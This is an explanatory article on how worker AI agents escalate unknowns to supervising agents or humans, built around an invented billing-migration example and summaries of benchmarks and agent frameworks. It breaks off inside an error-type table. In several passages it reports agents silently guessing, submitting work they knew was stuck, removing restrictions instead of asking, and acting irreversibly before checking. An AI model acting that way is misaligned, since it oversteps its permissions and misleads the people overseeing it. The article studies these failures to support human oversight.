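# How worker AI agents raise questions with supervising agents, and which questions reach a human

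## Workers, supervising agents and the routes a question can take

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents share one piece of work. In a common arrangement, a supervising agent takes a task from a person, divides it into parts, assigns each part to a worker agent and combines the results. Workers run into things they do not know, and often they have no person to ask. They can ask the supervising agent directly, or include the question in a report for that agent to deal with. Which of these questions reach a human depends on how the system's designers set it up.

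### How agents divide a task and report back

An AI agent is a large language model that takes actions as well as producing text. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool here is any action the surrounding software lets the model take, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. The model picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the job done.

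All of the model's information about a particular job has to fit into its context window, the text it can process at once. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, describes the window as "working memory for a session". When the window is nearly full, Claude Code summarises the older material and may lose an instruction that the user gave only in conversation.

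Splitting a big task among several agents is one way around the limit. The supervising agent, sometimes called an orchestrator or lead agent, divides the task, instructs the workers and combines their results. Each worker agent, which many products call a subagent, carries out one part of the task. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent draws up a plan and starts several workers, which search in parallel, each in its own context window. The lead agent then merges their results and starts more workers if something is still missing.

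Little information passes between a worker and its supervising agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a worker in Claude Code normally starts with a fresh context window, without the user's conversation or the files the supervising agent has already read. It receives the supervising agent's summary of the task, usually along with the project's standing instructions, and returns a summary when it finishes. So a worker can lack something the user said plainly earlier, because the supervising agent left it out of the message. The exception is a type of worker that Anthropic calls a fork, which inherits the whole conversation.

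Early on, Anthropic's lead agent would give workers instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Fuller briefs reduce the number of questions a worker has but can't eliminate them, because the supervising agent can only write down what it knows and foresees.

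### The billing case

The running example is an invented case with invented figures. A company moves its billing records from an old system to a new one. It gives the job to one supervising agent, which starts ten workers and assigns each a share of the work. The supervising agent then merges the workers' ten reports into one document for the people in charge.

The ten workers raise 50 questions (this figure and the next three are invented). The answers to 30 of them are in company files that the asking worker has not looked at or cannot access. Another 12 are design choices, where more than one answer would work and somebody has to pick. One example is whether the new system should store a postal address in one field or five.

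The remaining 8 are human-only questions, which the people in charge have reserved for themselves, however able an agent may be to answer them. One is whether the workers may delete duplicate customer records. An agent may be very good at recognizing duplicates and still not know whether the company wants one deleted. A refund or a legal dispute may depend on the second record, and the deletion may be irreversible.

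### Four kinds of unknown

An unknown is anything that a worker needs in order to proceed correctly and does not have. It helps to sort unknowns into four kinds, here with examples from the billing case:

- A missing fact. A column in the old database holds the codes 1, 2 and 3, and the worker does not know which of them means "paid".
- An ambiguous instruction. The brief says to move "active customers", which could mean everyone with an open contract or everyone who bought something this year.
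- An unstated preference. The new system can keep the old invoice numbers or issue new ones. Both work, the company probably cares which, and nobody has said.
- A missing permission. The worker knows which customer records are duplicates and how to delete them. It does not know whether it may.

Two unknowns of the same kind may need answers from different sources. The meaning of "active customer" is one of the 30 questions that the files can answer if the sales handbook defines the term, but reading will not settle it if two departments have disagreed over the definition for years. Permissions are the strictest kind. A file can record a permission that somebody gave, but a worker cannot infer one that nobody gave, and another agent cannot grant it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, no message from any agent counts as the user's approval for a pending permission prompt.

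*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, classifies the reasons for doing so differently, by when the problem appears. An agent can spot five of the eight scenarios before it acts: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes, and inadequate tools. The other three appear only during the work: a tool failure, conflicting evidence, and an emerging risk. The missing parameter and the ambiguous action correspond closely to the first two entries in the list above, and high stakes is similar to the missing permission. No scenario covers mere preference, presumably because a benchmark needs cases in which going ahead is plainly wrong.

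Sorting by time shows a difference that the four kinds hide. In 97 of the 263 task pairs that Liu and colleagues built, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. That proportion reflects how they designed the benchmark and doesn't estimate how often this happens in real work. Still, a supervising agent that takes questions only at the start will miss any problems its workers discover later.

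### What a worker can do with an unknown

A worker that meets an unknown has five options: guess, guess and say so, ask the supervising agent, ask a human, or stop. For the duplicate records, they come out like this:

| Option | What the worker does | What the human sees |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Guess | Deletes the duplicates and reports a clean customer table | Nothing, unless the deletion triggers a permission prompt |
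| Guess and say so | Deletes them and notes in its report that it assumed it could | The note, if the supervising agent passes it on |
| Ask the supervising agent | Holds off and sends the question up | The question, if the supervising agent passes it on |
| Ask a human | Holds off and puts the question to a person | The question itself |
| Stop | Leaves the duplicates alone and reports why | The reason, if the supervising agent passes it on |

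Guessing silently takes the least effort and is the hardest to catch, and models are prone to it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it was ambiguous, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The experiment covered question answering, not delegated work, but a worker with a folder of billing files is in a fairly similar position, and the files may well have the same effect.

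Models differ considerably in whether they disclose their guesses. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models each do 86 everyday tasks three times. Another language model labelled their behaviour, after a check found that its labels matched the human majority in about 84% of cases. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. In one example, a user who relies on public transport books a room based on a travel plan, and only then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

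Song and colleagues found that the smaller GPT and Claude models were the exceptions in their families, and designers who want to save money use small models as workers. Anthropic lists sending tasks to cheaper models among the benefits of subagents. Workers may therefore be less candid about their guesses than the model supervising them, though Song and colleagues did not test workers under a supervising agent.

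An agent needs a channel to ask a human a question. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team found users took needlessly long to answer questions asked in plain text. After two failed attempts, the team built a dedicated tool that shows the user a set of questions with options and blocks the agent's loop until the user answers. The main agent has this tool, but Claude Code's workers do not.

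Permission prompts do reach the human from a Claude Code worker. Anthropic explains that when a worker running in the background reaches a tool call that needs permission, the software shows the prompt in the user's main session and names the worker. But each prompt concerns a single action. The command that deletes the duplicates may well trigger one, if the settings do not already allow it. A worker that has misread "active customers" triggers no prompt, because the commands it runs on the wrong customers are all ordinary.

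Stopping is the safe choice if the worker stops in time and says why. Liu and colleagues give an agent credit for stopping only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification, not if it halts silently halfway. They found that some agents acted in the wrong order, cancelling a flight before noticing that no replacement was available. Each task in their benchmark has a version in which the agent should act and a version, with a single detail changed, in which it should hold back. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored under 50%. An agent acting at random would get at most 25%.

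These tests used models from spring 2026 and earlier. Newer models may well do better, but that isn't safe to assume, because the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to get tasks done. *LHAW* (2026), which removed details from the instructions for long tasks, similarly concludes that agents lack a robust way to notice missing information and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Some agents in its runs cut corners or removed restrictions instead of asking.

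### Why the question goes to an agent first

The most obvious reason not to let every worker ask a person is the time it would take that person. Suppose each question in the billing case takes three minutes to read and answer (again an invented figure). All 50 would take two and a half hours, most of it spent telling agents what is already in the files. If the supervising agent passes only the 8 human-only questions to a person, which is called forwarding, and handles the rest itself, the person spends 24 minutes. People who get too many requests also tend to start approving them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

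Waiting for a person to answer also slows the work. Anthropic reports that running workers, and the tools they use, in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Ten workers waiting for answers from one person, who may be in a meeting or asleep, could lose much of that time saving. A supervising agent is available whenever the workers are running.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets 20 workers run at once by default, and workers can start their own workers, up to three layers below the main conversation. Nobody can comfortably follow that many workers. If a question from the bottom layer is passed up one agent at a time, it goes through three agents before it reaches a person.

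The supervising agent can also keep answers consistent. It has the user's instructions and hears from all ten workers, so it can give the same answer to two workers who ask the same question. If one worker takes "active customers" to mean those with open contracts and another takes it to mean those with recent purchases, the new billing system will contain two incompatible sets of customers, even though each worker's report will look fine on its own. A single point of contact can catch the mismatch, and the human doesn't have to remember what they told the other nine workers.

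These are good reasons, but the human sees only what the supervising agent passes on. If that agent answers a question it should have forwarded, or leaves the question out of its report, the human can't tell from the report that anyone asked it.

Some systems let the user bypass the supervising agent and contact workers directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental arrangement in which each worker is a full session that the user can open, read and write to. In the billing case, a user could find the question about duplicates by opening the right session, but they would have to know to look, and they might have to search through all ten sessions.

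## Deciding what a worker should ask, and whom

Asking a question takes time, and so does repairing a wrong guess. If a designer measures both in minutes, a simple calculation can determine whether a worker should guess, ask the supervising agent or ask a human. The calculation only helps if the worker detects that it is missing information, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often don't.

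### Three options and their costs

Let L be the cost of a wrong choice, in minutes of work to find and repair it. The worker's own guess is wrong with probability p_g, the supervising agent's answer with probability p_s and a human's with probability p_h. Asking the supervising agent costs c_s minutes, and asking a human costs c_h. The expected costs are then:

- guessing: p_g L
- asking the supervising agent: c_s + p_s L
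- asking a human: c_h + p_h L

The worker picks the option that loses the least time on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a wrong answer is 0.30 for a guess (p_g), 0.15 for the supervising agent (p_s) and 0.02 for a human (p_h), and that a wrong answer loses L minutes. Asking the supervising agent takes 2 minutes. Asking a human takes 15, which covers reading and answering, the interruption, and the time the worker spends waiting. Guessing and asking the supervising agent lose the same time on average when L is 2 / (0.30 − 0.15), or about 13 minutes. Asking the supervising agent and asking a human lose the same time when L is (15 − 2) / (0.15 − 0.02), or 100 minutes. So the worker guesses when L is below 13 minutes, asks the supervising agent when it is between 13 and 100, and asks a human when it is above 100.

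Here are three questions from the billing case, again with invented figures and all costs in minutes:

| Unknown | L | Guess | Ask the supervising agent | Ask a human |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| How to name a temporary file | 10 | 3 | 3.5 | 15.2 |
| One address field or five | 60 | 18 | 11 | 16.2 |
| Keep the old invoice numbers or issue new ones | 300 | 90 | 47 | 21 |

Without a supervising agent, the worker would turn to a human once L passed about 54 minutes. The supervising agent therefore takes the questions where L is between 54 and 100 minutes, but only if it is clearly more accurate than the worker. If p_s rises above about 0.26 and nothing else changes, asking the supervising agent never has the lowest expected loss. The probabilities depend on the question as much as on the agent. p_s could easily be that high for a question about a file that neither agent has read, while the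 same supervising agent may be almost always right about something the user told it an hour ago.

A worker is also likely to underestimate L. If it misreads "active customers", it counts only the repairs to its own share of the records, perhaps 20 minutes. But if all ten workers misread the term the same way, the repairs take 200 minutes, and the question should have gone to a human.

The rule leaves out one easy option, looking the answer up. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) models the choice between answering a factual question immediately and searching first. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the model gives it immediately, and a smaller reward γ if the model searches first. Searching is better when γ times the chance of being right after the search exceeds the chance of being right without it. For the 30 billing questions whose answers are in company files, a worker that can open the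 files should make this comparison before it considers asking anyone.

L and the probabilities are hard to know in advance. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by building test tasks as optimisation problems, so that a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Some missing facts are decoys that leave the plan unchanged, so asking about them has no value, however uncertain the agent is. Real work has no such solver, and in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) the agent instead weighs the expected gain from asking against the effort it imposes on the user. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives across four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The agent either acts or asks the user, with no supervising agent in between.

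### Why the rule fails for human-only questions

The rule selects whoever gives the best accuracy for the price. A human-only question turns on who may decide, and accuracy doesn't settle that.

In the example of the duplicate customer records, suppose the supervising agent has read years of company correspondence and can predict the company's answer 99 times in 100, and that L is 300 minutes (both figures are invented). The expected total is then 5 minutes if the worker asks the supervising agent and 21 if it asks a human. Under the rule, the supervising agent answers and the worker deletes the records. Setting an enormous L to send such questions to a human would backfire, because once p_s is lower than p_h, every increase in L widens the supervising agent's advantage. As agents get better at predicting people's answers, the rule leaves fewer questions to people.

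The agent may well predict correctly what a person would decide, but if a customer later sues over a deleted record, the company will need to point to a person who actually decided to delete it. The quantity p_h is also odd here. A human can be wrong about what code 2 means, because the old database determines its meaning. But if the person in charge decides to keep the duplicates, that is the company's decision, even if it is unwise.

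A worker should check whether a question is reserved for a person before it weighs whether asking is worth the interruption. The list of reserved questions has to come from the limits that people set on the supervising agent's authority. When the agent can nearly always predict a person's answer, avoiding the interruption is a fair reason for the people in charge to delegate the question, perhaps for a whole class of records at once, but it doesn't entitle the agent to delegate the question to itself.

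### Where the rule comes from

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a two-option version for machines that read printed characters, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The machine either names a character or rejects it, leaving it for another procedure such as inspection by a person. If a correct reading carries no penalty, a rejection carries a penalty of c and an error carries a penalty of L, the machine should reject whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds c / L. A worker agent faces the same comparison when it chooses between guessing and asking a human who never errs. With c at 15 and L at 100, the machine rejects any character it has more than a 15% chance of misreading.

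Chow assumes that the machine has the true probability of each character given the image, but a worker agent has at best an estimate, which may be inaccurate.

The idea of layers comes from economics. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano asks why firms have several levels of problem solvers. In his model, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to fewer specialists, who have learned to solve the rarer ones. Acquiring knowledge takes effort, and each question takes the helper's time whether or not the helper knows the answer. Layers keep routine questions away from the people whose time is scarcest.

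In Garicano's model, workers either know how to solve a problem or know that they can't, and they never mistake a wrong solution for a right one. Language models regularly make this mistake, so an agent in a hierarchy can pass an error upward as a finished result.

Unknowns that a worker fails to notice can waste more time than better routing could save. Suppose a worker notices only 60% of its unknowns (an invented figure) and guesses on the rest without realising it. With L at 300, each unknown it notices takes 21 minutes, because it asks a human, and each one it misses loses 90. The average is about 49 minutes, more than twice what a worker that noticed every unknown would need.

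### Do models know when to ask?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on software engineering tasks and on writing SQL database queries. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, for a total of 1,131 pieces. This left the tasks with missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent had a tool for asking a human, played by a language model that released a missing piece only if the question targeted it.

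They scored the questions on recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking) and precision (the share of its questions that were relevant). The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, with all information supplied and with the option to ask.

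| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL gaps found | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software gaps found |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

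The drop in solved tasks overstates the problem for ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and an agent failed a task if it missed a single gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all the gaps in a task with four only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is more useful to a designer, but it is still low. The models date from early 2026 and newer versions exist, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

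As in *Knowing but Not Showing*, noticing a gap and asking about it were separate skills. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without any sign of doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway, in 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as its alignment failures.

Telling a worker to ask more can help, but the effect depends heavily on the model. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave six models software issues either in full or in a version that GPT-4o had stripped of detail, and recorded whether the model asked anything in its first three turns. When told only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the stripped issues and asked needlessly about 8% of the full ones. When the prompt called questions critical to success, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. With the same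 change, the share of stripped issues that DeepSeek-v2 failed to ask about rose from 31% to 94%. Under the stronger prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt.

All six models are old now, but the differences between them suggest that an instruction in the brief such as "ask if anything is unclear" needs testing on the model that will receive it.

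Evidence from actual use is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a related sample of times the agent stopped, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for credentials or other access and 11% to get approval for an action.

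Anthropic interprets the trend as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The data don't show how many questions Claude should have asked but didn't. Complex tasks may also offer more occasions to ask. Claude also had a user at the keyboard in these sessions, unlike a worker under a supervising agent.

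### Training models to ask

If asking is a skill that standard training neglects, developers can try to train it directly. Trinh and colleagues did this with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the final reward aside, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the training discourages the model from taking up the human's attention with less promising questions. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though they tested on only 30 tasks of each kind.

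Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, a clarifier, to monitor an agent's work and decide whether to ask the user a question. The model assigns a probability to a text describing what the user really wants, once before the question and again after the answer. The clarifier's reward, the information gain, is the rise in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the length of the text. Not asking earns zero, so a question that adds only noise scores lower than not asking.

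Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average task success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions and found that success peaked at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. Their test set was small, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Missing information explained only some of the failures, since their base agent solved just 18% of tasks even when it had the user's full intent from the start.

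Information gain is a poor way to decide when a worker should ask permission. If the company nearly always approves deleting duplicates, the model learns almost nothing new from the answer, so it gets almost no reward for asking. A clarifier trained this way would learn to skip the confirmations that a person wanted to give in each case.

### Which agent should put the question to a person?

So far the worker has chosen whether to ask its supervising agent or a human. A system can also let the supervising agent question the user before it assigns any work. *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements on 1,000 conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants, hotels and trains. A supervising agent routed each request to one of five specialists. GPT-4o ran all the agents and played the user.

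| Who may question the user | Average success over five runs | Average turns |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nobody | 53.7% | 6.53 |
| Specialists only | 54.9% | 5.53 |
| Supervising agent only | 55.5% | 5.11 |
| Both | 58.4% | 4.86 |

The 62.3% reported in the abstract for the last arrangement is its best single run. On average across runs, letting only one level ask gained one or two points, about the size of the variation between runs, and letting both ask gained nearly five. The conversations also got shorter because the agents collected the necessary details early.

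Acikgoz and colleagues divided the questions by the knowledge they require. The supervising agent, which had no access to the booking databases, asked about general things like the size of the group. The restaurant specialist asked about cuisine and which of the available restaurants the user preferred. In the billing case, the supervising agent can likewise ask what "active customers" means before any worker starts, but only the worker in the old database will discover that 200 invoices (an invented figure) have no currency.

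This is some evidence for giving workers a way to send a human the questions that arise from their own material. The evidence is limited because the simulated user answered immediately, no matter how many questions it received. Every question also went to that user, so the experiment doesn't show how well a supervising agent would have answered instead.

### Checking a worker that doesn't ask

A supervising agent can also look for signs that a worker is uncertain instead of waiting for a question. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a system called HASSUM that does this. For each answer from a worker, HASSUM generates four more answers to the same prompt, with some randomness, and measures how much they differ in meaning.

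The software uses two measures, semantic entropy and semantic density. For entropy, it groups answers that mean the same thing and computes H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of answers in group i. Five answers that agree give zero, and contradictions raise the value. For density, it maps each answer to a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then measures how tightly the points cluster. Vague answers lower the density. If density is below 0.8 or entropy is above 1.1, the supervising agent usually asks the worker again, switches to another worker or consults several at once. The entropy limit is lenient, since five answers that split two, two and one among three meanings have an entropy of about 1.05 and pass.

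With the measures on, accuracy rose from 70% to 78% on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and from 19% to 41% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. It fell from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 45% on MuSiQue, where the worker has to combine facts from several sources. There, asking again mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones. Knowlton and colleagues ran most configurations only once and on parts of the benchmarks, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

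The method can't catch a worker that is consistently wrong. In one run using entropy alone, the worker named the wrong founder of the University of Pittsburgh, its answers agreed closely enough to pass, and the error went into the final answer. Stronger workers may make this problem worse. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small local workers with GPT-5.4, average entropy dropped from 0.95 to 0.06, but the whole system's accuracy stayed about the same, at over three quarters. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably came from answers that hardly varied.

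In the billing case, HASSUM would be useful if the worker interpreted "active customers" differently from one sample to the next. It would do little about the duplicates, because a worker that assumes it may delete them will probably assume so in all five samples, and none of the supervising agent's remedies involves asking a person.

### How long should a worker try before asking?

Some practitioners have the opposite complaint, that their agents ask too much. In *The Escalation Trap*, Atlas Whoff, who describes running five agents at once for several weeks, proposes that an agent contact its supervisor only when it has finished or when it faces a blocker that it can't resolve within ten attempts. The agent would settle all other doubts itself, including questions of preference, and log its decisions so that the supervising agent can read them later. Whoff says most apparent blockers are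 resolved by the third or fourth attempt. The evidence is one person's experience, without measurements.

The advice has some merit for missing facts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find. They asked roughly four questions per issue and learned about as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Asking everything at the start doesn't work well either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL task descriptions but no access to the databases, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%.

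Waiting also makes an answer less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in more than 6,000 runs in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They withheld one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked. They reason that an answer can improve only the work that doesn't yet depend on a wrong assumption. On one benchmark, counting the best of three attempts, agents succeeded in 80% of cases with the full instructions and in 40% when they never learned the goal. Agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded in 78% of cases, and those that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded in 50%. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped.

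Answers about a missing data source lost value more slowly. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when they learned the source 10% of the way through a task, 36% when they learned it between 30% and 50% of the way through, and 33% when they never learned it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but their own results on software tasks with a missing constraint contradict this. On those tasks, agents succeeded 68% of the time when they got an answer 90% of the way through, compared with 56% when they never got one.

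Runs on the benchmark with the missing goals took only 6 to 20 actions, so ten attempts would use up at least half of a run. An answer about the goal would have lost most of its value long before then. In a task with hundreds of steps, ten attempts might be harmless. A limit set as a share of the expected work makes more sense than a fixed count, and it should depend on the kind of information that is missing.

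A worker that doesn't know what code 2 means in the old billing database can reasonably check several files before it asks. If nobody has written down whether the company wants to keep its invoice numbers, more searching won't reveal the answer, so the worker should ask as soon as a quick search finds nothing. When a worker lacks permission, repeated attempts are dangerous because the tenth way of deleting a protected record may work. A worker does better to read first without changing anything, then ask, and start on the parts that don't depend on the answer while it waits. It can reasonably record the small guesses that remain in Whoff's log, provided the supervising agent reads the log before other workers build on them.

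## Building a channel for live questions

A worker agent needs a way to send a question and get an answer early enough to affect its work. Several agent frameworks provide such a channel. They differ mainly in who sees the question first and what happens if nobody answers.

### One question from start to finish

The library subagents-pydantic-ai, from the software company Vstorm, adds workers to agents written with the Python framework Pydantic AI. A worker can question the supervising agent, which the library calls the parent, through a tool named `ask_parent`. Going by the steps in Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions*, a question in the billing case would run like this:

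1. The developer switches on questions for the worker and sets a maximum, say three per task.
2. The worker finds the codes 1, 2 and 3 in the old database and no file that explains them. It calls `ask_parent` with the question "Does code 2 in the invoice table mean paid or partly paid?"
3. The library puts the task into a state called WAITING_FOR_ANSWER, and the worker stops.
4. The supervising agent calls `check_task` with the task's ID and gets back the text of the question.
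5. It calls `answer_subagent` with the same ID and the answer "Partly paid".
6. The worker resumes with the answer.

In synchronous mode, the supervising agent skips step 4. It is already waiting for the worker, so it sees the question immediately and must answer before it can continue. In asynchronous mode, the supervising agent does other work and sees the question only when it next checks the task. Running ten workers side by side requires asynchronous mode. If the supervising agent checked every ten minutes, for example, a question would wait five minutes on average before the agent saw it.

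The maximum prevents endless rounds of questions. Vstorm suggests one or two for simple tasks, three to five for complex analysis and five to ten for exploratory work. A worker that has no questions left should use its best judgement or return partial results. But the maximum covers every kind of question, so a worker that has used its three on status codes and address formats can't ask whether it may delete the duplicates, and it shouldn't rely on its best judgement to delete them. A designer could exempt requests for permission from the maximum.

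The agents exchange messages over what Vstorm's *Protocols API* calls a message bus. Its function for asking questions gives each question an ID so that the answer can be matched to it. By default, the function waits 30 seconds for an answer and then reports a timeout. That may be enough for an agent, but a person will rarely answer so fast. If the answer comes later, the call is no longer waiting for it, so the bus puts it in the worker's general message queue, where it has no effect unless the worker checks.

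The bus can also pass every message it sends to a logging function. However, the code hands an answer that arrives on time straight to the waiting call without logging it. The log therefore contains the questions and the late answers, and a developer who wants a full record has to log the on-time answers separately.

### Waiting or carrying on

`ask_parent` stops the worker until the answer arrives. The worker could instead send its question, state an assumption, carry on, and correct the work later if the assumption was wrong. Suppose the answer takes W minutes to arrive, the assumption is wrong with probability p, and undoing the work takes R minutes on top of the W minutes wasted. Waiting then loses W minutes, while carrying on loses an average of p(W + R) minutes.

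Suppose p is 0.3 and W is 6 minutes (all figures in this example are invented). If undoing the work takes 5 minutes, carrying on loses 3.3 minutes on average and is the better choice. If undoing it takes an hour, carrying on loses about 20 minutes, so the worker should wait. But if the question needs a person who is in meetings for three hours, waiting loses 180 minutes and carrying on loses 72 on average, even though undoing the work still takes an hour. A slow channel therefore makes guessing look sensible for questions where a quick channel would have made the worker wait.

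The calculation assumes that the worker can undo what it did, which rules out deletions, and that it has nothing else to do. Often it could move other records while it waits, but a tool that pauses the whole task prevents this. A small project on the Berlin Chaos Computer Club's code server avoids the problem. In a code change titled *new AgentRequest::AskOperator + AgentResponse::QuestionQueued*, an agent that asks the operator gets a notice that its question is queued, and the answer arrives later as a separate event.

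The same change made the software notify whichever agent asked the question when the answer arrives. Previously it always notified the managing agent, so a worker could wait for an answer that somebody had already given.

### Channels in other frameworks

In Claude Code's agent teams, which are off by default, each agent has a mailbox, a JSON file where the software writes incoming messages. According to Anthropic, Claude Code delivers these automatically, so the lead agent doesn't have to keep checking, and the sender gets an error if the write fails. The recipient also learns that the message came from another Claude session, not from the user.

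A question in a mailbox is an ordinary message, though. The team's shared task list has only three states (pending, in progress and completed), so it doesn't distinguish a worker waiting for an answer from a busy one. Claude Code also removes the team's directory, including the mailbox files, when the session ends, so anyone who wants to check later which questions went unanswered has to save the files before then.

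In agent teams, a worker in plan mode, where it can read but not change anything, sends its finished plan to the lead for approval. Claude Code approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it, so the request is not a real question and the approval does not mean the lead has checked the plan. The worker's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission prompts.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects agents from different makers that can't see each other's tools or memory. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine states for a task, including two that interrupt it, input-required for a question and auth-required for an authorisation. By default, the client's call to send a task returns only when the task ends or enters one of these two states, so a client that waits learns of a question as soon as the worker raises it. A client that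 doesn't want to wait can check periodically, keep a stream open or register a web address for notifications.

A2A Project's *Life of a Task* adds that the client can continue a task by sending a message with the task's ID, but can't restart a finished task. If a worker marks its task as completed and mentions an open question in the result, it can act on the answer only in a new task. Workers with open questions should therefore enter the input-required state before they finish.

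The A2A protocol doesn't specify who answers a question. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes input-required as a need for "additional user input", but the user is whoever sent the task, which may be another agent. The agent framework AG2 passes the question to a function that the developer supplies, such as one that prompts a person at a keyboard, and then continues the same turn. AG2's *Advanced* notes that the prompt does not appear in the final response, so somebody who reads only that response can't tell that the worker asked anything.

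AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, explains that an A2A authorisation request travels up the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers and how long it lasts. Unless the designer adds that detail, a "yes" to deleting duplicates could cover the records the worker has found so far or every duplicate it ever finds.

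LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes, and a worker can be a smaller graph inside the main one. Code in any node can call `interrupt()`, which saves the current state and waits indefinitely for a reply. LangChain explains that the interrupt reaches the outermost graph however deeply the worker is nested. The question therefore bypasses the supervising agent and goes to whatever person or program runs the whole system. If several workers interrupt at once, each reply has to include the ID of the question it answers.

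Interrupts work by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If a developer wraps the call in code that catches every error, that code also catches the question, and nobody sees it. When a reply arrives, the node starts again from its beginning, so the worker repeats anything it did in that node before asking. A billing worker that inserts an invoice and then asks about its currency would insert the invoice again. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the question. A worker can't pause at all without a checkpointer, the component that saves its state.

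Microsoft's Agent Framework falls between `ask_parent` and LangGraph. A sub-workflow sends a request to its parent workflow, which can answer it or forward it. This is flexible, but it needs a rule about which requests the parent may answer.

### Questions a worker doesn't think to ask

A worker can use these channels only if it notices that it is missing something, and the tests in the previous section suggest that many workers don't. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a module called AgentAsk that checks the messages between agents. Each time one agent hands a result to another, the module reads the message and its recent context, then either lets the message pass or asks one of the two agents a short question.

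They first had annotators label the messages in 824 logs from multi-agent systems, and sorted the errors into four types. The billing examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share in the logs | Example from the billing case | Settled with one question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
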